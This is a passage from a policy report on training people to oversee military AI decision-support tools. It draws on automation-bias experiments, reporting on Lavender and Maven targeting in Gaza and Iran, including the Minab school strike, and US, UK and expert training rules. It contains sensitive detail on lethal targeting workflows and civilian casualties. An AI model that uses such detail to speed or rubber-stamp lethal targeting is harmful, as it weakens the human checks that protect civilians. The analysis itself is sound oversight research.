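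Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures are probably a poor measure of distrust in either group, so they are weak evidence that the cadets' caution about bad advice did not make them reject more good advice. With five easier images each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected the advice.

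*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) is one of the few recent studies of AI training that assigned people to it at random. In the study, 141 people did an exercise in which they played the part of a language model going through its training, and 133 did a different activity. Those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 55.2 points against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both activities discussed AI's limits. The higher self-rating is weak evidence that the exercise worked, because beginners' overconfidence would also produce one.

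Doctors are a harder test because they can check the machine's advice against their own professional knowledge. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared two groups of trained doctors, one given some erroneous recommendations by a language model and the other given only sound ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that AI-literacy training did not eliminate automation bias. This agrees with the 2010 review, which dealt with alarms and gauges rather than current AI. Since all the doctors had taken the training, the trial cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

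### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Skitka's first experiment suggests that telling personnel a system's error rate is not enough to meet measure G. Students on average believed the aid was only about 82 per cent reliable, when it was 94 per cent reliable, but they still obeyed most of its wrong directives. People can learn from an overall error rate that some of the output is wrong, but not which part.

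A general description of the aid can also mislead. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch when told the algorithm had been extensively tested. Cadets responded more strongly, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. People who adjust their trust to what they hear about a system depend on whoever describes it, often the company that sold it.

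More specific information might help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed a display meant to give doctors a reason to look harder at particular cases. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which led the trial, it combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. But if the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence, the display would show the error in the reassuring colour, and the user would have even less reason to check.

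Explanations of the machine's reasoning have a mixed record too. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased predictions made clinicians less accurate and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the machine's output less effort than accepting it blindly. A targeting display that shows the original image next to the label would meet that condition, but a paragraph of fluent justification would not, because the operator would have to check the paragraph as well.

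### Skill in the task

People who are good at the underlying task tend to rely less on the machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, those who got every practice image right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

The clearest numbers come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion on the screen, accuracy collapsed:

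| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the machine's suggestions were good, so a unit that judged its readers only on ordinary days would not see the difference expertise makes. When the machine was wrong, expertise more than doubled the share of correct readings, but even the experts got more than half wrong. The machine was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, a high rate, so the figures should not be applied directly to hospitals or headquarters.

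Smaller studies have found similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the more advanced trainees' odds of being swayed were about one-eleventh of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). With so few participants, an effect this large is likely to shrink in a bigger study.

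Some researchers think laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used specialists on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it among such specialists found much weaker evidence. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's suggestions. This is a fair criticism of experiments on students and the general public, and a soldier deciding whether to fire has a strong incentive to check. But the radiologists were also specialists doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

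*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that more experienced professionals relied less on AI, and warns that this may lead them to underuse correct advice. It also found that time pressure increased the influence of the AI's advice.

Working with AI can also erode people's own skills. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after routine work with AI. Analysts who identify vehicles in drone footage might lose skill in the same way. Regular practice without the machine would be the natural remedy, though nobody in these studies tested it on soldiers.

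### What better review is worth: an illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these findings interact. Suppose a decision-support system makes N recommendations, of which a share e are wrong. People really review a share r of them, as opposed to clicking "approve", and a reviewer who looks at a wrong one spots the error with probability d. Then:

Errors let through = N × e × (1 − r × d)

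Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If people review all of them and spot one error in five (d = 0.2), 80 errors get through. If training raises d to 0.5, 50 get through. But if the trained people have time to review only a quarter of the recommendations, 87.5 errors get through on average, more than when untrained people review everything.

Those two values of d are close to those of the least and most experienced radiologists when the suggestions were wrong. That gap reflects experience in the job, so a one-day course is unlikely to close it. Skitka's results give a more modest estimate of what a briefing can do. Her unwarned students let through 64 per cent of the wrong directives and her warned students 43 per cent, so r × d rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The experiment cannot show whether the warned students checked more often or checked better.

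Suspicion also has a price. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct recommendation with probability f, then:

Correct recommendations rejected = N × (1 − e) × r × f

Suppose the training that raises d from 0.2 to 0.5 also makes people more suspicious in general, so that f rises from 0.02 to 0.05.

| Case | r | d | f | Errors let through | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, everything reviewed | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 80 | 18 |
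| After training, everything reviewed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 |
| After training, a quarter reviewed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 87.5 | 11.25 |

With full review, training prevents 30 errors but also leads users to reject 27 good recommendations. That is worthwhile if an error is at least nine-tenths as harmful as the loss of a good recommendation. If the machine improved until only 1 per cent of its output was wrong, the same training would prevent three errors and lose about 30 good recommendations, so an error would have to be about ten times as harmful as a lost recommendation. Most people would accept that trade-off when the error is a strike on a family home and the loss is a postponed attack, but for an air-defence crew, the rejected recommendation may be to intercept a real missile.

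The formula covers only what the machine recommends, so it excludes omission errors. It also treats r and d as independent, although a reviewer who has more cases to review per hour will probably look less carefully at each.

Most importantly, it assumes that people choose what to review at random. Operators who know where a system is weak can do better. If the quarter they review contains 60 per cent of the errors, they catch 30 of the 100 instead of 12.5. This requires knowledge of that particular system but no extra time.

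Armed forces could measure these quantities themselves by running an exercise that mixes known errors into sound recommendations, without telling the reviewers which are which. They would then count the errors the reviewers catch and the good recommendations they reject. Repeating the exercise some months later would show how long the effects of training last, which the experiments so far do not.

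## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The formula for missed errors suggests that training does little for reviewers who have no time to use it. Critics of AI-supported targeting say that reviewers in war normally lack this time because software proposes targets faster than people can check them, so a qualified reviewer approves them much as an unqualified one would. The best-known cases for testing this claim are Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023 and the American-Israeli war against Iran in 2026. In both wars the armed forces used decision-support systems, and officials said that people still checked the targets or made the final decisions.

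### Lavender and the Gospel

The main account of Israel's systems is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. In it, six intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender, software that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible bombing targets. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* explains that the software ranked everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. According to the version of the investigation in Dawn, the officers said that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people.

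The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings and facilities to bomb. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". However, the reported error rate and review time are for Lavender.

One officer said that reviewers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The same passage, quoted in Longreads (2024), adds that the army knew the Lavender software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. Another officer, called B. in a Common Dreams report, said the check took "just a few seconds".

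If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Reviewers could catch a woman marked by mistake, but no amount of training would have helped them catch a man with only a loose connection to an armed group, because the check did not cover that.

All of these accounts come from anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes part of them. In a reply quoted by the AI Incident Database, the military rejected the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of targets. Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military had acknowledged the previous November that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, and that it did not deny that Lavender existed. The rule and the reported practice could both be real, because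 a 20-second check can count as an examination if the rule sets no minimum time and names no sources to consult.

Little is known about the reviewers' training, so we cannot tell from Gaza whether well-trained people fail under this kind of pressure. According to the officers, staff knew the error rate, which system-specific training would cover. But as in Skitka's experiment, they could not tell from the error rate which answers were wrong, and the army had not required them to find out.

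### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Nobody disputes that AI helped. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled the strikes and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

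Palantir's Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to carry out the strike.

Anonymous sources told The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), that Maven suggested targets during the planning, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. They also said that the American version ran partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that the system also drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If so, reviewers had to check those justifications as well as the targets.

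Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which oversaw the campaign, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told the Post that under the usual procedure, staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, typically a three-star officer, approves it. The time these steps took in Iran is not public. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this does not measure the time each one received, because planners had built their lists beforehand and many people could work in parallel.

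There is also little public information about training. Stanley says Maven has over 50,000 users and mentions a fourfold increase in users. If that increase refers to Maven, about three-quarters of its users were new to it. The statement does not include the number of users trained on Maven. Its only training figure is for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, where more than 30,000 of 1.2 million users, or about one in 40, had received training.

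The September 2026 hearing in Washington mostly added arguments rather than facts. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions.

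### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. A video shows a cruise missile striking a nearby building. Munitions experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Centcom officers had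 created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency provided.

The matter is officially still open. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June was saying "Mistakes are made." Crust News relays a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided to hold back the investigation, which had been nearly finished for months, until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November, according to O'Connor.

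The legal allegations, as reported, concern outdated data rather than AI. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said that the failure to update the targeting database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) alleges that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

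Whether AI contributed is harder to establish. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and a former official warned in the Post against assuming that Maven was involved, since the site had probably been on a target list already. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg by September. Despite that headline, the investigators named overreliance on AI as only one contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Some Centcom personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence that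 its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible, and none shows that Maven or Claude chose the school. If the officials are right, Centcom's staff relied too heavily on Maven because they misunderstood what it did, and system-specific training could have corrected that mistake. An instructor could have told them in a few minutes that Maven did not check whether the intelligence was still current.

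Such a course could not have prevented other failures. An American analyst had noticed the changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The Decoder, which relays the Los Angeles Times, treats the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Meanwhile, the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target, according to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine, so people had reviewed and approved the record more than once.

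Senior officials received warnings that target intelligence for Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to a CNN report described in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to CNN's sources, bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the school strike. Erfan reports that the order for a large assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past wars. Cuts had reduced Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

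### The objection from speed and volume

Steven Feldstein, a former American official who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. He said operators then have so little time to review each one that "mistakes will be made". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, told the Post that pressure to find more targets grows with the pace of a war.

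A trained reviewer working under a quota or a short deadline may know the system's weaknesses but have no chance to look for them. The training could even do harm, because a certificate makes a hasty approval look careful. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put rules, standards and guarantees in place. A training requirement might be one of those guarantees, but on this view it could not justify continuing to base targeting decisions on AI in the meantime.

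Lavender fits the objection well, if the officers' account is right. Minab fits it less well. The target was a fixed building on an old list, and the United States had more than six years after the analyst's note to correct the record, a job one analyst could have done in an afternoon. An official told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent reprinted, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. Speed probably mattered at the end, when the record was one entry among thousands. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that old targets may have missed a fresh check because of the pace and scale of the operation.

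The time available to review each target depends partly on how many reviewers an army assigns. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 complained in a 2021 book, quoted by Progressive Hub, of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The table gives the total working time for reviewing Lavender's reported list and for reviewing a thousand targets, roughly the first day's number in Iran.

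| Time per target | 37,000 people | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 6 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 167 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

A hundred reviewers working ten hours a day could spend ten minutes on every name on Lavender's list in just over six days, or an hour on each of a thousand targets in one day. These estimates are optimistic, since qualified reviewers are scarce in a war and some identifications need new intelligence, not just more reading. Still, the 20 seconds seems to reflect a decision about staffing and urgency more than a limit of the technology.

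### What training can do about the pace

Defenders of training can answer that if people set the pace, training should reach those people. It can begin with a minimum review time for each target. Exercises with planted errors, run at different speeds, would show how fast is too fast for reviewers to find them, and commanders could write the resulting minimum into their orders. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 40 reviewers working ten hours each can handle 800 targets a day, and the rest have to wait. A weakness of this approach is that a commander who sets a minimum can also suspend it.

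Courses can also have trainees practise rejecting a target while a superior presses them for an answer, and teach them what to write down and whom to call if the superior insists. The harder problem may be how seniors respond, because by CNN's account of Minab, staff gave warnings and their seniors went ahead anyway. Commanders would therefore need to practise receiving a refusal. A rule that blocks a target until a named person has resolved the warning would probably help more than either kind of practice.

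Commanders can also learn to slow down. In an exercise they could choose the pace and afterwards see which errors got through. They would have good reasons to resist, because a mobile missile launcher may be gone in half an hour, and two people familiar with Maven told the Post that its speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. But commanders can take longer over a building that has stood for years, because it will still be there the next day. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which makes it hard to believe that all 13,000 strikes of the first month were urgent.

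Incentives favour speed and scale over restraint. Stanley presents the move from days to seconds as proof that the approach works, and asks how to extend it to more than three million users. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An officer who spends a week on a course about restraint, then hears strike numbers every morning afterwards, will probably focus on the numbers. So the reply holds only if training comes with binding orders and enough reviewers. Measure G of the Political Declaration sets no limit on how fast people may use a system.

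### Evidence that would decide the question

An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could run the exercise with planted errors on reviewers with and without training on the system, allowing 20 seconds, five minutes or half an hour per target. If the trained reviewers did better only when they had several minutes, critics would be right about fast reviews, and armed forces would know roughly how much time reviewers need for training to help. If training helped even at 20 seconds, the objection would be too strong. A second experiment could put trained and untrained commanders in charge of the pace, under pressure to deliver strikes, and record whether the trained ones slowed down.

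Wartime records would be more convincing. The useful ones would show how long personnel spent on each target, how many targets they refused, how often superiors overruled those refusals, and what the strikes hit. The strike results matter most, because a unit that rejects many targets may be careful or may be rejecting good ones. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, Lewis said, armed forces cannot tell whether their tools make things better or worse.

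The Pentagon's report on Minab could show whether the reviewers who passed the site had training on Maven, how long they had to look at it, and whether the warnings reached them. If they had good training and an hour for the review, the findings would weaken the argument for training. If they had an hour but no training, the findings would strengthen that argument. If they had only a minute, the findings would support the critics, regardless of the reviewers' training.

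Erfan reports that since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It may well catch the next outdated record, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that Maven will catch every one, so they will need to learn how often it fails. The Israeli military also uses Maven, according to five people who spoke to the Post, and its instructors could use the unpublished report to find out whether their own staff are making the same assumption as Centcom's staff did.

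## What operators must learn: American and British rules and a research toolkit

Someone must be responsible for telling the people who use a system like Maven what it does not check. Within an armed force, directives and regulations assign that responsibility, and superiors can enforce them as no diplomat can enforce measure G of the Political Declaration. The United States has had a training rule for autonomous weapons since 2012, and the United Kingdom issued one for military AI generally in 2024. Both rules require training, but neither sets a performance standard that operators must meet.

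### The American directive

The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in 2023 with a version of the same title that keeps most of the training provisions. The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The military departments must develop training alongside a weapon's doctrine and tactics. In 2023 the Pentagon added that all three must be "applicable to the system in question". The departments must then certify that operators have completed training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. This is close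 to measure G, and the Geneva draft text contains similar wording.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Training comes up only at the second approval, when the officials must verify that the training, interface and doctrine have proved able to support "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that operators and commanders use the training. The timing makes sense because crews can hardly practise on a weapon that has not been built. But it means that the officials judge the training after the Pentagon has paid for the weapon, when refusing to field it over weak training would be expensive.

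The duty to certify applies only to operators, whom the directive defines as people who operate a platform or weapon system. Commanders have to understand the weapon too, but nobody has to certify that they do. The directive sets no training hours, test or interval between reviews, and its glossary has no entry for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hawley similarly criticized the lack of a definition for "positive human control" of Patriot.

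Some weapons are exempt from the senior approvals, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage equipment and not people. A Patriot battery guarding an air base and Aegis on a cruiser both seem to fit that description. Their crews still need certification, but the three officials do not have to examine the training, even though the best-documented training failures involved systems of this kind.

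The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the duty to certify operators, so the directive still formally requires a service that rushes a weapon into war to train its crew.

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The 2023 revision refers only to "sufficient confidence" that they will. There seems to have been no revision since. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists nothing after January 2023, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for an update that July because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters for training because it determines which weapons go before the three officials.

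### Software that only recommends

The 2023 directive applies only to weapon systems, so its coverage of targeting software is uneven. If a weapon's own software points out possible targets to its operator, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and the operator needs certified training. A headquarters platform that does the same for many weapons may not be covered. If the Pentagon regards Maven as planning software, the directive did not require anyone to teach Centcom's staff that Maven would not flag outdated intelligence.

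Newer American requirements are too general to close this gap. The defence authorisation act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to cover AI in its annual cybersecurity training. That may help staff protect data and recognise tampering, but it will not help them judge a target recommendation. The Pentagon also trains some users of GenAI.mil, but a course on a general-purpose assistant would teach them little about Maven's faults. General training may also carry a risk, since Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may make some people rely on it more.

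### The British rules

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, has a much wider scope. It covers autonomous systems, image recognition, decision-support tools and even language models used in personnel work, and excludes only things like search engines and low-risk office software. It would also cover a British equivalent of Maven.

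JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones, and its training provisions use both. Managers must give all staff appropriate training and supervision until they are competent, and must bring in outside help where the ministry lacks expertise. Each major part of the ministry has a nominated person responsible for ensuring that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced for their role and the kind of AI involved.

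The training's content is mostly recommended rather than required. Planners should consider what users need in order to understand a system's behaviour and limits and to adjust their trust to the conditions. The Ministry of Defence does not use the word "must", but it calls it "essential" that trainees face unusual cases that strain the team and force it back to older ways of working. The RAF board that criticised the Patriot crew's generic training would probably have supported this. The provision also covers people who decide whether to employ a system, so it applies to the commanders who approve its use.

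JSP 936 is weakest on competence. When the ministry published it, there were no set competency profiles for any role specific to AI, so the nominated person had to ensure that staff were suitably qualified without a list of the qualifications. In its cover note, the ministry calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. It also promised a review at least every two years, so the first was due in November 2026.

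JSP 936 is stronger on accountability for AI. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the ministry says they all have, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Every year, each organisation's executive board must send a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That official also decides on projects with a critical ethical risk, unless they go to ministers.

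An auditor could use this process to ask whether the crew of a particular system had passed a test on it. But JSP 936 does not list training records among the evidence, and a statement covering a whole organisation's AI could easily omit one badly trained unit. Outsiders can check even less, because JSP 936 does not require the Ministry of Defence to publish the annual statements, although the ministry has published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The second part of JSP 936, which contains the guidance on assessing ethical risk, was not public either, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

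The most useful provision for instructors may be the requirement that every model for real-world use come with information on its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses, even though it doesn't mention training. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a newer handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that provides templates for this information. A "model card" records a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a "system card" does the same for the whole system and its surroundings. Developers and testers are usually the first to learn how a system fails, and the cards give them a routine way to tell course writers.

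### What the AutoPractices experts recommend

The AutoPractices Project set out to work from the bottom up, unlike governments, which write their rules from the top down. Its team, led by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark, asked people who build, test, use or study military AI what they thought worked. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) collaborated on the resulting toolkit.

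*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) describes the method. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team ran an open-ended survey and held one-to-one interviews. It sorted the answers into eight themes, including training and education, and discussed a draft "map of practices" at two workshops in May and June. The project had 47 participants by July 2025 and 49 by the end. They included current and former military personnel, lawyers, academics, civil society representatives and people from industry, and came from every continent except Antarctica. Participants also commented on the draft toolkit.

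This is a broad group, but the results are expert opinion. The team chose participants for their expertise and did not publish how many came from each profession, so readers cannot tell how many had ever trained a crew. Before it asked anyone, the team had also listed training among the themes it expected to find. Nadibaidze writes that this list did not dictate the analysis, which may well be true, but it is no surprise that such a group favours training. Some participants were already prominent in the debate, including Shanahan, the retired general, and Hepworth and Assaad, who proposed "meaningful human command". Nobody tested whether units that follow the practices make fewer mistakes, so "best" here means that knowledgeable people recommend them.

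The toolkit divides a system's life into nine stages, the fifth of which covers education, training and how people and systems fit together. The AutoPractices Project recommends teaching everyone involved what the system is for, and teaching operators to use its interface within the limits its planners set. It also recommends that personnel keep practising how to cross-check the system's output, and that they learn about automation bias through simulations and hands-on work before they use the system for real. The experiments on practice with failures give this last recommendation some support.

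Courses should also cover excessive and insufficient trust in AI, fatigue, and information overload. Operators should learn to notice when a system is malfunctioning or when an enemy has hacked or jammed it, and know what to do next. They also need some idea of how networked AI systems affect one another. Instructors should update the training whenever the system changes.

The three texts overlap a good deal, but they differ in whom they bind and in what happens after training:

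| | Department of Defense directive | Ministry of Defence JSP 936 | AutoPractices Project toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding within the Pentagon | Binding within the ministry, with room for exceptions | Advice |
| Systems | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Most military AI, including decision support | Any military AI, especially for decisions on force |
| People | Operators and commanders; certification for operators only | All staff who work with AI | Everyone from policymakers to operators |
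| Main content | Capabilities, limits, tactics, enemy action | Behaviour, limits, unusual cases, trust | Interface, cross-checking, automation bias, failures |
| Who checks | The military departments, and senior officials for some weapons | Named officers and annual statements | Nobody |
| After an update | New senior review if the change is substantial | New tests of the AI, with users involved | Revised training |

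The toolkit gives the most detail about what people should learn, and is the only one of the three that names automation bias. It has no enforcement mechanism, and it lets each organisation choose its exact training measures according to its resources. The American directive has the clearest certificate but covers the fewest systems. An armed force could sensibly combine the American certificate, the scope of the British rules and the toolkit's content, but it would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

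### An illustrative training file

The example file below is for a fictional aid that labels vehicles in drone video as missile launchers, military lorries or civilian vehicles. Its numbers are invented to show how such a file could work.

| Part of the file | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, for daylight video in one named region |
| Known failures | Labels snow-covered lorries as launchers; misses vehicles under netting; relies on a map that may be out of date |
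| Practice | Cases of every known failure, with feedback after each |
| Test | 100 new cases at the pace of real operations, 20 of them with planted errors: five false targets, five wrong labels, five missed vehicles and five outdated map entries |
| Pass standard | Catch at least 16 of the 20 errors, including three of each kind, and wrongly reject no more than eight of the 80 sound outputs |
| Refresher | Full test every six months, with a 25-case check halfway |
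| After an update | New notice, lesson or test, depending on what changed |
| Signature | An instructor from outside the operator's unit |

The test includes several kinds of error because, in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had experienced missed alarms were no better at spotting wrong diagnoses. The limit on wrong rejections stops a trainee from passing by distrusting everything. If real operations allow five minutes per case, the test takes a little over eight hours, which is a long time to spend testing one operator on one system.

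A shorter test would be cheaper but would let more weak operators through by luck. Take an operator who catches only half of all errors. If the test has five planted errors and the operator must catch four, the chance of passing is about 19 per cent. If it has 20 and the operator must catch 16, the required share is still 80 per cent, but the chance of passing falls to 0.6 per cent. A good operator who catches 90 per cent of errors would reach 16 about 96 per cent of the time. (These figures ignore the minimum for each kind of error and assume that all errors are equally hard to spot.)

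Adding more cases would not fix one weakness of the test. Trainees know that it contains errors, and one output in five is wrong, so they will be more alert than on an ordinary day when the aid has been right all week. Instructors could compensate by occasionally planting an error in a routine exercise without warning.

The six-month interval is a guess, and the check at three months would help replace it with evidence. If many operators do badly on that check, the unit should shorten the interval, and if almost none do, it could lengthen the interval to save time.

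An approving commander would need a shorter file, which could cover the aid's known failures, the conditions for which testers have approved it, the minimum review time, and practice at receiving a subordinate's warning.

### When the software changes

Suppose the supplier retrains the aid on winter images and delivers version 4.3, which gets 50 of every 1,000 outputs wrong, down from 80. Version 4.3 handles snow much better, but it sometimes mistakes buses for launchers, which version 4.2 did not do. Suppose also that operators catch 70 per cent of the errors they have learned to look for and 20 per cent of the rest.

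| Situation | Errors operators look for | Other errors | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2, operators trained on it | 60 | 20 | 46 | 34 |
| Version 4.3, operators trained on 4.2 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| Version 4.3, operators retrained | 50 | 0 | 35 | 15 |

In this example, the update removes more than a third of the machine's errors, but people miss slightly more errors than before because they are still watching for snow. A short lesson on buses would cut the number of missed errors by more than half. The figures are invented, and an update that removed errors without adding new kinds would help even untrained users. But nobody could tell from an operator's certificate for version 4.2 which kind of update had arrived.

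Someone has to find the problem with buses before anyone can teach users about it. JSP 936 handles this well by requiring testers to check old behaviours as well as new ones after an update, because a retrained model can lose abilities it used to have, a fault known as "catastrophic forgetting". It also requires users to take part in testing updates. This gives testers the perspective of people at the control station, but only those few users will learn about the new fault unless someone passes it on.

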